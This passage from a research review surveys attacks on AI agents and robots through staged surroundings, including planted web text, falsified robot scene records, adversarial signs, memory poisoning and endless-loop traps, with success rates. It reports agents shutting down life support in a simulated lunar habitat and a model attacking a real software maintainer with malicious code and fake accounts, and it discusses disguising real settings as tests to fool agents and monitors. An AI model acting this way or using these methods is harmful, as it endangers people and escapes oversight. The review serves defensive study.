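| Zhang and colleagues | One uploaded picture | Access to the model's internal workings |
| Jin and colleagues, planted text | One email, post or product description | Trial runs of the agent on the same task |
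| Dong and colleagues | One document that the agent reads for its task | A rough idea of the form's fields |
| Jin and colleagues, false dialogs | An app that the user installs | Trial runs of the agent on the same task |
| Li and colleagues | An app that the user installs | Typical tasks for that app |
| Zhan and colleagues, false passages | One to five of every ten search results | The claim that the agent will check |
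| Zhan and colleagues, mazes | Entries in an index of papers and their references | The topic of the agent's review |

An attacker with little control over the page often has to know more about the agent. An attacker using a picture needs to know the model's internal workings, and one using a product description needs to rehearse the attack. The most worrying exception is a popular web page, because anyone who can edit it or comment on it may reach many users without knowing anything about their agents. Any seller can also write a product description and use it to steer a personal assistant's recommendations.

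POTEMKIN changes search results directly, but Zhan and colleagues note that an attacker without direct control could achieve something similar by manipulating search rankings or adding entries to a database that accepts public contributions. A maze takes more work because the attacker has to get both the invented papers and the links between them into the index.

The studies measured success differently, so their success rates do not show which route is most dangerous. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 15 trials, Li and colleagues counted presses of a harmless button, and Dong and colleagues counted forms that nobody sent. The experiments on screens also used research set-ups without the protections that companies build into their browsers.

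The routes also differ in how an agent can check what it reads. An agent that reads a false web page can look for another source, and an agent that reads a seller's description can compare it with the user's order. But inside a malicious app, the attacker may have written the warning, the button that supposedly resolves it and the message confirming that the button worked. The agent would have to leave the app to find independent evidence, for example by asking the user whether the account needs verifying.

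## How can a room be staged against a robot?

A household robot told to pick up the bread has to work out from the room which object is the bread, where it is and how to reach it. An attacker can mislead the robot by moving objects, putting up a sign or altering the robot's description of the room. Researchers have tried all three, and there is good evidence that robots rely on false descriptions and follow signs. There is much less evidence that a rearranged room can mislead a robot about what its user wants.

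### From the scene to a movement

In a typical design, cameras and other sensors record the room. Perception software turns the recordings into a description of the objects, their properties, their arrangement and what the robot can do with each. A language model called the planner reads the description and the user's request, then writes a list of steps. A controller turns each step into movements, and the results go into the description for the next round.

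In some robots, the planner receives the camera image instead of a written description. Other robots use a single model, with no separate planner, to turn the image and the request directly into movements.

An attacker can introduce false evidence at three points in this process. If the attacker moves an object, the robot may misjudge what the new arrangement means, even if the sensors and the description are both accurate. If the attacker adds a sign, a model that can read images may believe or obey its words. If the attacker alters the stored description, a person standing in the room would see nothing wrong, because the room hasn't changed.

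### False records of an unchanged room

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, studied Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI), an attack on the stored description. The attacker picks a goal in advance, such as making the robot take a tomato instead of the bread, and changes only the records relevant to it. These records may describe an object's properties or position, what the robot can do with it, the stage of the task, or the result of the last action. The false records must keep the usual format, agree with one another, and mention only existing objects and actions the robot can perform. They contain no separate command. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the model, the controller or the room.

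This attacker needs more access than someone who posts a comment or a review, because the robot's own software generates the description. The study does not specify how the attacker gets that access, and mentions manipulated perception and corrupted maps only as possibilities. Its success rates therefore measure how often the attack works once a false description is in place, not how easily someone could put it there. A planner with no other view of the room also has little to check the description against.

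The researchers' benchmark, ESTI-Bench, uses three simulated set-ups. ProgPrompt writes household tasks as short programs, VoxPoser plans the movements of a robot arm, and AI2-THOR provides indoor scenes with objects to handle. An attack succeeds at the planning stage if the robot adopts the attacker's goal in its plan, and at the execution stage if the simulated room ends up in the state the attacker wanted. Both success rates cover only the tasks that the robot completed correctly without an attack, which were between 25.3% and 70.0% of the total.

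| Planner | Set-up | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 100.0% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 97.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 98.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 91.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 91.1% | 44.4% |
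| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 100.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 100.0% | 50.5% |

The study compared ESTI with five other attacks. One placed an ordinary command in the description, another (EIRAD) added a string of disruptive text, and three came from BadRobot, a set of jailbreaks for robots. The paper's reported gains of "up to 89.32% and 43.69%" are percentage points, and both come from Qwen in AI2-THOR. ESTI reached 100.00% for planning and 50.49% for execution there, while the best rival rates were 10.68% and 6.80%. Other gains were much smaller. With DeepSeek in VoxPoser, ESTI's execution rate was 42.1% and the best rival's was 39.5%, a difference of about one task if the rates cover 38 tasks, which would fit the percentages.

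The planted command is the most useful comparison, because it used the same attacker goals as ESTI and appeared in the same part of the planner's input. In AI2-THOR, Qwen adopted the attacker's goal in 5.8% of tasks when it came as a command and in 100% when it came as false records. The figures were 6.7% and 47.6% for GPT-5.6-luna, and 88.5% and 100% for DeepSeek. A planner that ignores planted commands can therefore still accept false evidence.

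The false records had to be well made, however. The researchers also ran versions of the attack with one feature removed, apparently with DeepSeek in AI2-THOR, since the rates for the full attack match:

| Version of the attack | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| No last-minute update of object names and conditions | 98.1% | 44.2% |
| No requirement that the altered records agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
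| No matching of each false claim to a suitable type of record | 12.5% | 6.7% |

Without suitable records, the false claims did far worse than the plain command. The update made little difference, probably because the researchers had already checked that every attack goal was possible in its scene.

### Why many corrupted plans fail

Across the three set-ups, DeepSeek adopted the attacker's goal in 99.1% of tasks on average, but the robot achieved it in only 45.8%. The robot has to find the right object, reach it and perform each action in an order that the room allows. Some plans left out a necessary step or included an impossible one. Others needed an object that was unavailable or out of reach, or an action that the robot could not perform. False records can also make the attack fail, since a false location may send the robot to a place where the object is not.

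Part of the gap probably reflects the robots' ordinary limitations, because they also failed many tasks when nobody was attacking. A test in which the user openly asked for the attacker's goal would show how large that part is. More capable robots may well carry out more of the corrupted plans. A failed attack can still disrupt the user's task, because the robot may change its target or route before it gets stuck.

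Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on a humanoid robot. The user asked it to walk a set route once and return to its starting point. When given the altered description of the room, it left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The researchers wrote both the original and altered descriptions by hand, because the robot did not send camera images to its planner. The test therefore shows that a false description can change where a real robot goes, but not that an attacker could produce one through the robot's sensors. The paper gives no success rate for this test.

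### Signs that robots read as commands

An attacker can use a sign against a robot without access to its software. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs in view of drones and vehicles controlled by models that process images. A language model proposed short phrases and revised them based on the target model's responses. A search program then chose the best combination of phrase and colours. The attacker had to know the robot's task and prompt and be able to query the target model, but did not need to know how the model worked internally.

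The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
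| Drone identifies a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Self-driving car chooses an action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

For the last two rows, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them from a small robot vehicle with another vehicle in its way. In a separate flight simulation, a sign on a cluttered roof made a drone land there in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

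A sign like this usually works more like a command than like staged evidence. In the vehicle test, GPT-4o detected the obstacle and noted the risk of a collision, but still directed the vehicle to go ahead because of the sign's instruction. In most tests, the wording mattered more than the colours. When the drone had to identify a police car, poorly chosen words never worked on GPT-4o, even in the best colours, whereas well-chosen words in plain colours worked 86.5% of the time.

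Some signs do give false evidence, though. The sign on the cluttered roof labeled it safe for landing, and in the police car test the attacker put the police department's name on a civilian car. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies a similar problem in household robots, where printed text on or near an object can make the model misidentify it. The robot may then handle the wrong object while trying to do what its user asked.

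In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of text more directly. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets and a paper note, then asked models to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. No robot carried out the plans. Across all 20 notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

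Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one marking the default basket for fruit, never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a safety system or another authority succeeded in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the user's request. The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of all successful attacks, so the models had generally read the text and based their actions on it.

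Every request in the experiment already said which basket to use or gave a sorting rule, so the robot had no missing detail to infer. The failure of the labels therefore doesn't show that robots ignore them. If a user had only asked the robot to put the fruit away, a label on a basket would have been useful evidence, and a false label might have misled it.

One of the notes posing as an authority falsely stated that a calibration update had disabled the blue basket, instead of giving an order. It succeeded 89% of the time with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini. GPT-4o replied that it could not do what the user had asked and chose another basket. The note resembles the false messages about locked features in phone apps.

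### Ordinary objects in the wrong place

Few experiments have tried to mislead a robot only by placing or moving ordinary objects. The largest is *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), in which an attacker rearranges things already in the room so that a normally safe action causes harm. For example, a robot asked to clear a desk may pull out an object that is holding up something heavy. For each trap, the researchers also built a safe version of the scene and a control version in which they moved the same objects without creating the danger.

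In simulation, five models that control robot movements caused the harmful outcome in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes and in at most 1.4% of control scenes. On real robots, the pooled rates were 82.4% and 1.2%, with 420 trials in each condition. These robots were not especially reliable even on the safe tasks, completing only 59.0% of them. The hazards were visible, since ten volunteers who looked at 30 of the scenes judged about 96% of them correctly as safe or dangerous.

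The traps involving supports, swinging doors and obstacles are good examples of staging a room, and they caused harm in 50% to 100% of trials on the real robots. Some of the other traps don't clearly depend on rearranging objects, such as those in which the robot grips a bottle too loosely or follows an instruction to put plastic in a hot pan.

In these scenes, the robots understood their user's goal. The user wanted a clear desk and the robot tried to clear it, but it did not consider what would fall. In simulation, most of its actions were the same in the safe and dangerous versions of a scene. The attack therefore exploits the robot's poor prediction of consequences, and even a robot that understood its user's wishes perfectly could still cause the accident.

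Adding an object can also make a planner accept a dangerous request it had refused. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) took 846 tasks that Google's planner Gemini Robotics-ER 2 had refused as unsafe, used an image editor to add one everyday object to the picture of the scene, and asked again. They tried up to 20 objects per task, and at least one reversed the refusal in 20.2% of tasks. On average, any one added object reversed the refusal 5.7% of the time, compared with 0.24% when they repeated the request with the original picture.

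In one case, the planner refused to move a bowl of hot soup from a patient's bed to a cart beside a heart monitor, because the soup might spill. It agreed after the researchers added a water bottle to a lower shelf of the cart, although the bottle made the task no safer. On a subset of 192 tasks, objects from a fixed list worked almost as often as objects chosen for the task (19.0% and 20.7%), so the objects don't seem to act as evidence that the request is safe. The refusals are unstable, especially when the danger comes from combining an ordinary request with an ordinary scene. Lin and colleagues did not test the attack in a real room.

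The closest example of objects creating a false impression is older and involves no language model. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes an attack on self-driving software in which someone puts a cardboard box on each side of a single-lane road. The boxes leave the lane clear, but the vehicle stops permanently, as if it could not pass.

There is little evidence that objects alone can mislead a robot about what its user wants. A direct test could adapt the orchard scene in which Shah and colleagues' robot saw two apples in a basket and picked more. An attacker would put the apples in the basket, and researchers would measure how often a current planner inferred that the owner wanted the rest picked.

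## Can staging change what an agent takes its job to be?

In most of the robot experiments, the robot kept its user's goal but misjudged its surroundings. Attackers can also target the goal itself, and an agent that reads its instruments correctly may still conclude that its job differs from what its developer or user told it. The evidence for this comes mostly from written messages that reach the agent alongside true information. In the most extreme case, the agent's job is to keep four people alive.

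### A lunar habitat and a message about whose job it is

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. The simulator is a modified version of one that began as research at NASA. The four crew members cannot leave or rescue themselves, and the system prompt gives the agent a standing duty to keep them alive and able to work.

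The agent works up to 24 shifts, called watches, of four simulated hours each. In each watch it checks the air and the equipment and reads a communications feed. For the first six watches, the feed contains only true readings. From the seventh watch on, the attacker's text appears after the readings. The attacker cannot falsify a sensor, operate any equipment or change the system prompt. An agent that cuts life support still sees accurate readings as the air worsens, and can switch the equipment back on at any time.

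The lethal scripts have twelve blocks of text, one per watch. The first nine argue that keeping the crew alive is not this agent's task, without naming any equipment or asking for any change. The next two name the two units that remove carbon dioxide and the unit that makes oxygen, and tell the agent to set the power of all three to zero. The last block repeats the argument until the episode ends. The four main scripts give different reasons: the habitat is a rehearsal and the crew are part of the exercise, another station has taken over the duty, the crewed phase of the mission has ended, or running more equipment than necessary counts as failure.

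Habdank also kept the attacker's words the same while varying how the system prompt described the channel that carried them. In the trusted framing, the prompt described the channel as the agent's own commission, to be treated as its assignment. In the others, it described the channel as communication from peers, text of unverified origin that was explicitly not an order, or additional text whose status the agent had to judge for itself (the "unlabelled" framing).

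As a control, some agents also had a routine of reading the feed twice in each watch and comparing the two copies. A separate script used the same style of persuasion to try to get them to skip the second reading. Skipping it has no physical effect, so if agents give human life special weight, they should refuse the lethal request more often than the request to skip the reading.

Habdank ran 893 episodes with eleven versions of Claude, GPT and Grok. Of these, 720 episodes from ten versions passed technical checks. No agent shut down life support in 38 full-length episodes without an attack. With the lethal scripts, agents shut it down in 90 of 288 episodes. The whole crew died in 35 episodes, 30 of them under the lethal scripts and five under a variant that contained no request to change life support. In another 12 episodes, one to three crew members died after a shutdown.

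### Agents that worked out the harmful step themselves

In 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent cut life support before the script had named any equipment. Habdank calls this pattern a derived-action trap, in which the agent draws a harmful conclusion from premises in the text and acts on it.

Habdank finds three elements in the scripts. They define success as a visible state of the habitat, not as an action. They give a reason why the duty to the crew does not apply. They also describe the agent as already having a character that the shutdown fits. First shutdowns clustered around the blocks that defined success, which suggests that this element matters, but no experiment removed the elements one at a time.

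After receiving the second block of the rehearsal script, one Grok 4.6 agent switched off both carbon dioxide units and oxygen distribution. In the next watch it also switched off oxygen generation, water processing and ventilation between modules, which was more than the whole script called for. It received the names of the equipment seven watches later, and four watches after that the whole crew was dead.

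The variant with no shutdown request is strong evidence that the agents were not just anticipating an order. After the same first nine blocks, the agent received a harmless request about communications and an instruction to keep every life-support setting in force. Agents still cut life support in 26 episodes, always during the first nine blocks. In the trusted framing, they did so in all 11 episodes with Grok 4.6 and five of six with Grok 4.7.

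After a shutdown, model families differed in when they restored life support. Under this variant, Grok agents restored it only in the watch when the text told them to keep it running. Under the ordinary lethal scripts, which never changed their argument, Grok agents reversed a shutdown in only one of 36 episodes. GPT-5.6 agents did so in 39 of 48, and they were more likely to after a high carbon dioxide reading (in 20% of watches) than after a low one (7%). So GPT-5.6 agents responded at least partly to the air, whereas Grok agents followed the text both in shutting life support down and in restoring it. In 26 of the 45 episodes in which agents of any family restored life support, they later shut it down again.

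Agents that refused had usually reached the same conclusion as those that complied. After a single block that mentioned no equipment, a GPT-6 Astra agent replied that it would not shut down life support for four living people. Unlike the agents that complied, it did not accept the conclusion as legitimate. A filter that searches incoming text for dangerous requests would have found none in most of these cases, for much the same reason that detectors of hidden commands miss a false comment in a ticket.

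Some agents also had evidence the attacker could not alter. If another station had taken over the habitat, its actions would have shown up in the readings. If the crewed phase had ended, four people would not still have been moving between compartments on a work schedule. The claim that the habitat is a rehearsal is harder to check, because the readings would be the same either way.

### How far trust in the channel decided the outcome

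The table shows the share of lethal-script episodes in which agents shut down life support. It combines results from both versions of the system prompt and several scripts, so small differences between cells mean little.

| Model | Trusted | Peer | Unlabelled | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 17 |
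| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | not run | 0 of 24 | not run |

Claude Sonnet 5 never cut life support in 13 episodes across three of the framings. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cut it in five of ten episodes, but a configuration error makes its framings hard to compare with the others.

The trusted framing helps the attacker a lot, because the system prompt tells the agent to treat the channel as its assignment and does not specify whether the channel may override the duty to the crew. An agent that cuts life support has therefore resolved a conflict between two of its developer's instructions, though in a terrible way. The setup is a fair test of what happens once an attacker has taken over a privileged channel, but Habdank does not estimate how hard that would be.

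Someone who can only post a comment or a review is closer to the untrusted framing, where only GPT-5.6 failed. Those four failures are harder to interpret because the system prompt described the text as unverified, while a heading above the text called it the agent's commission. Habdank replaced the heading in some Grok 4.6 episodes and found no sign that it mattered, but did not repeat the check with GPT-5.6.

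GPT-6 resisted the attack much better than GPT-5.6. With the same prompt and script in the trusted framing, GPT-5.6 agents shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes, while GPT-6 agents did so in one of 33 and restored it a watch later. But GPT-6 faced only the script about another station, and nearly all the GPT-5.6 agents that fell for that script also restored life support before the end. Nobody has tested GPT-6 on the scripts that led GPT-5.6 to leave life support off until the end in 15 of 16 episodes, or rewritten the attack for GPT-6.

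The success rates describe attacks that Habdank had selected because they worked. The scripts went through nine versions and about twenty scenarios, mainly against Grok. In the main comparisons, each model family faced a script that had already succeeded against it, so comparisons between families are weak. The groups are also small, and no shutdowns in six episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. Because of quirks in the simulator, one to three crew members also died in 19 of 590 full-length episodes without any shutdown. The ordering of the channels is better supported than the individual rates, because it held for both Grok 4.6 and a GPT-5.6 model when they faced the same three scripts.

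The comparison with the harmless request is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Agents did not refuse the lethal request significantly more often in any combination of model and framing. In the trusted framing, 13 of the 17 GPT-5.6 agents given a lethal script let at least one watch end with life support switched off, but only five of the 17 given the harmless request ever skipped the second reading. This may not mean that the agents value a routine above four lives, because the two requests differed in other ways. An agent could check the claim about the second reading against its own system prompt, but it could not call another station to ask who was on duty. The lethal scripts had also been refined more. And in about half of the 23 combinations, both attacks always failed or both always succeeded, so those combinations are no evidence either way.

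### A seller that borrows the user's own reasons

An attacker can gain something useful without replacing an agent's duty outright, by getting the agent to promote one option while it continues to help its user choose.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a seller who knew nothing about the user. Each task offered three options. The seller's option always met the user's basic requirements, but was sometimes worse than the others in quality and cost. The seller's material gave the assistant three general directions: keep this option at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer specific help with adopting it. The assistant, running on GPT-5, used its ordinary permissions to look up the user's needs and wrote the personalised argument for the seller's option itself.

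Six language models played the users, with 144 tasks for each combination of user model, environment and type of material. The three environments are research systems for proactive agents. The table shows how often the simulated user approved the seller's option, averaged over the six models:

| Environment | Neutral material | Material with directions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
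| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

(Rounding accounts for the differences of 0.1.)

Much of the effect in PARE came from the personal reasons. With GPT-5 also playing the user, approval was 43.8% when the material contained only an instruction to favour the option, and 79.9% when it also contained an instruction to connect the option to the user. Offers of help without that connection lowered approval to 34.0%, even though the assistant recommended the option nearly every time. In a replay of 43 proposals, expanding the impersonal version from 446 words to 970 raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while a shorter proposal that correctly matched the product to the user reached 90.7%. Simulated users rejected every proposal that recommended the wrong configuration for them.

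The 77.4-point gain in PARE includes the ordinary advantage of a personal recommendation over an impersonal one, because with neutral material the assistant almost never used what it knew about the user when it recommended the seller's option. ProPerSim better shows what a seller adds when the assistant already personalizes its advice. There, the instruction to connect the product to the user added only 4.9 points, and most of the attack's effect came from getting the assistant to recommend the option about twice as often.

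In a second experiment, the user and assistant had up to five exchanges about decisions such as whether to join an event or take on unpaid work. The assistant supported the outsider's goal in 23 of 25 conversations under attack, compared with eight without the attack. The user fully approved the goal in six conversations under attack and two without. So it's easier to get the assistant to support the goal than to get the user to approve it, at least when the user has real reasons to say no.

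All of these users were language models, and real people may be easier or harder to persuade. The material also contained planted instructions, so the experiment tests instruction injection and does not show what a seller could achieve with slanted product facts alone. It does show that the damage is hard to spot, because the user gets a relevant recommendation with true reasons and the seller never sees the private facts behind them.

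### A preference that nobody had

The seller's influence lasts only as long as its material is in the context, but an attacker who plants a false preference in an agent's memory can influence tasks the user has not thought of yet.

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot access the agent's memory directly but can, through ordinary interaction, get the agent to save a rule of conduct there, such as always using one particular tool. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a harmless task, so only the memory could carry the rule over. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 36 tools from each of two common toolkits for building agents, and gave each tool a safe and a risky version.

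The agent used the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of tasks. It never did so with clean or harmless memories. Rules that changed the order of steps, such as moving an audit to after a payment, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of tasks. The influence on tool choice persisted in every trial after more than 30 rounds of interaction. It also returned in every trial after someone had explicitly corrected the agent, probably because the correction changed the conversation but left the saved rule in place.

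These rates are so high partly because the agents were using memory as intended. Memory exists so that an assistant will follow saved preferences, and an entry doesn't usually show who caused it to be saved. Because the saved text is a rule, the attack resembles a command about as much as it resembles false evidence. But the agent follows the rule as something its user once wanted, and no stranger's message is in view when it acts. How easily an outsider can get such a rule saved will depend on the product, though it is presumably easier with an assistant that talks to many people than with one that talks only to its owner.

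### A job that is never finished

An agent also has to judge when its job is done, because its loop runs until the model stops calling tools. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to distort that judgment with text in material the agent retrieves. The attacker wants the agent to keep working and run up its user's bill, not to give a wrong answer or take a harmful action.

The team designed ten kinds of text. Some are false evidence, such as an invented score showing that the work is only partly complete. Others are closer to commands or flattery, such as fake system notices and praise for carrying on. The team tested all ten on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. They repeated each combination five times. On average, the attack made agents take 2.33 times as many steps.

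The team then built LoopTrap, a program that probes an agent to find out what tends to keep it working, such as deference to authority or a habit of double-checking, and writes text tailored to that tendency. This raised the average to 3.57 times the usual number of steps, with a maximum of 25 times. Agents were more vulnerable on open-ended tasks than on those with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. That fits the idea that false signs matter most when the agent cannot independently tell whether it has finished.

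The averages cover eight models, from GPT-4o mini (2024) to Gemini 3 Pro, so they mix older and newer systems. They also combine false evidence with explicit instructions, and the tools were simulated. A step limit set outside the model would also cap the cost, regardless of the model's estimate of its progress.

### Does it help if the agent suspects a staged scene?

When an agent notices something artificial about its surroundings, whether it becomes more careful seems to depend on what it suspects. Suspecting that someone is trying to manipulate it is a reason for caution, but suspecting that none of the people involved are real can be a reason to stop worrying about them.

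Habdank tried to make the habitat believable, replacing placeholder names and fixing a frozen clock after agents had noticed them. The agents then stopped calling the place a simulation in their reports, but the word still appeared in their recorded reasoning, where it was available. Grok 4.7 used "simulation" or a closely related word before the attack began in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), compared with 11 of 140 (8%) for Grok 4.6.

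Suspicion that the habitat wasn't real made no visible difference to whether agents cut life support. In both the trusted and peer framings, five of the six Grok 4.7 agents had used words suggesting this suspicion before the attack. All six cut life support and kept it off in the trusted framing, and none cut it in the peer framing. Counting words is a crude measure, because an agent might think of the habitat as a modelled system without doubting that it exists. There were also too few agents without such words for a comparison. GPT-5.6 returned no reasoning, so it is unknown whether suspicion contributed to GPT-6's improvement.

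An agent has already made the opposite mistake outside a simulator, treating real people as part of a staged exercise. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

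Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", although nobody had staged anything to give it that idea. In replays reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of notes for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not real. It also cited the maintainer's mention of AI tools and an invitation to contribute. All of these are common in real projects, so they should hardly have changed its belief. Other arguments were circular, such as the claim that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger.

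The replays used a summary of the model's earlier work, the kind agents write when their context fills up. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was genuine. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions. With about four clarifications, when asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications.

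Adding an explicit section that told the model not to attack had a much bigger effect than the 16 clarifications alone. With both, the model attacked in three of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly emphasize that three is too many, but the prohibition mostly worked where the factual clarifications had not. Grok agents in the lunar habitat behaved similarly, restoring life support when told to but ignoring the air itself.

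Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's thinking motivated reasoning, since every faulty argument they identified supported the conclusion that would let it finish the task. They suspect that training had rewarded such conclusions, but they had no access to the training process. Their replays were simulated, so a model that doubted its surroundings was partly right. They think this had little effect on the results for Mythos 5. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis because it was too suspicious for its results to mean much.

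A broader test used 100 simulated security exercises and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six in 8% or fewer. In its reasoning, Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so believing the scene was fake did not always keep it within its instructions.

Suspecting a test of conduct, by contrast, seems to make a model less likely to attack. Several newer Claude models often considered that the exercise might be testing whether they would behave well, and they rarely or never attacked. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

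### Why an attacker might make a real setting look like a test

If an agent behaves differently when it thinks its surroundings are unreal, attackers have a reason to make real surroundings look unreal. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested such an attack on a real system.

However, it has happened by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. An attacker would have to create the same false belief on purpose, by planting signs of an exercise in a repository, a web page or a stored note. Franklin and colleagues already list phishing disguised as a security exercise among their traps.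 The signs might not need to be very convincing, given what Mythos 5 accepted as proof.

Such an attack could also be hard to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation also relies on the agent's mistaken view of its surroundings.

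Convincing an agent that its work is only an exercise may not be easy. The rehearsal script in the lunar habitat is the nearest thing to a direct test of this, and with Grok 4.7 it succeeded six times out of six through the trusted channel and never through the peer channel. A current model may not accept a stranger's claim that everything is an exercise. The attacker would also have to suggest the right kind of test, since a setting that looked like an examination of the agent's conduct might make it behave better. Agents also seldom seem to start out suspecting a test in ordinary work, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal traffic.

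The incentive disappears if the agent would act the same way whether or not the people were real. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent in the habitat took roughly this position, writing that it did not need to know whether the crew were flesh or simulation. That rule is sound for life support but works less well for security work, where an agent has to attack simulated targets that it would be wrong to attack in reality. An agent doing that work needs a statement of what is in bounds, and an attacker must not be able to write that statement.

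## How often do these attacks succeed, in tests and in the wild?

Published success rates for attacks through an agent's surroundings range from almost zero to 100%. Much of this spread arises because researchers give attackers different numbers of tries and define success differently. Outside of tests, security companies have found plenty of planted text on public websites, but they rarely know whether any agent acted on it.

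### How researchers build a red-team test

In a red-team test, researchers attack an agent in an isolated environment. Many of these tests build on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), two of whom helped create AgentDojo, describe its design in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

AgentDojo simulates four settings: office software with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel booking service and the chat service Slack. Each of its more than 900 tests pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails while the attacker wants the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The designers marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file, and the attacker's text goes there among ordinary material.

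When the agent has finished, AgentDojo runs a short program that checks the simulated environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. It also runs each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request to see whether the agent is able to do it. Otherwise, an agent that didn't know how to make a bank transfer would appear to have resisted an attack that required one.

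An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Many add utility under attack, the share of users' tasks the agent still completes when the planted text is present.

Checking the final state is a more reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded than asking another model. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge from an agent's first response whether an attack was working, then compared its judgments with AgentDojo's own checks. When the target was GPT-5, only 29.4% of the attacks that the judge counted as successful had succeeded.

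AgentDojo tests attacks that plant commands. Because it measures success only by what the agent did, researchers could use the same design to test attacks that plant false evidence.

### Attacks that another model writes and revises

Hofer and colleagues used 80 of AgentDojo's pairs to compare two automated ways of writing the planted text. GCG needs access to the target model's internal workings, and adjusts strings of characters around the attacker's request until the model is likely to comply. TAP needs only the target's replies. It has a language model write several versions of an attack, try them on the agent and rewrite the most promising ones. The researchers also compared attacks made for one pair with "universal" attacks made to work across many tasks.

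| Method | Success against Qwen3-4B | Success against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, one pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, one pair | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% |

Qwen3-4B is a small open model, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from attacks built on open models, because outsiders cannot access GPT-5's internals.

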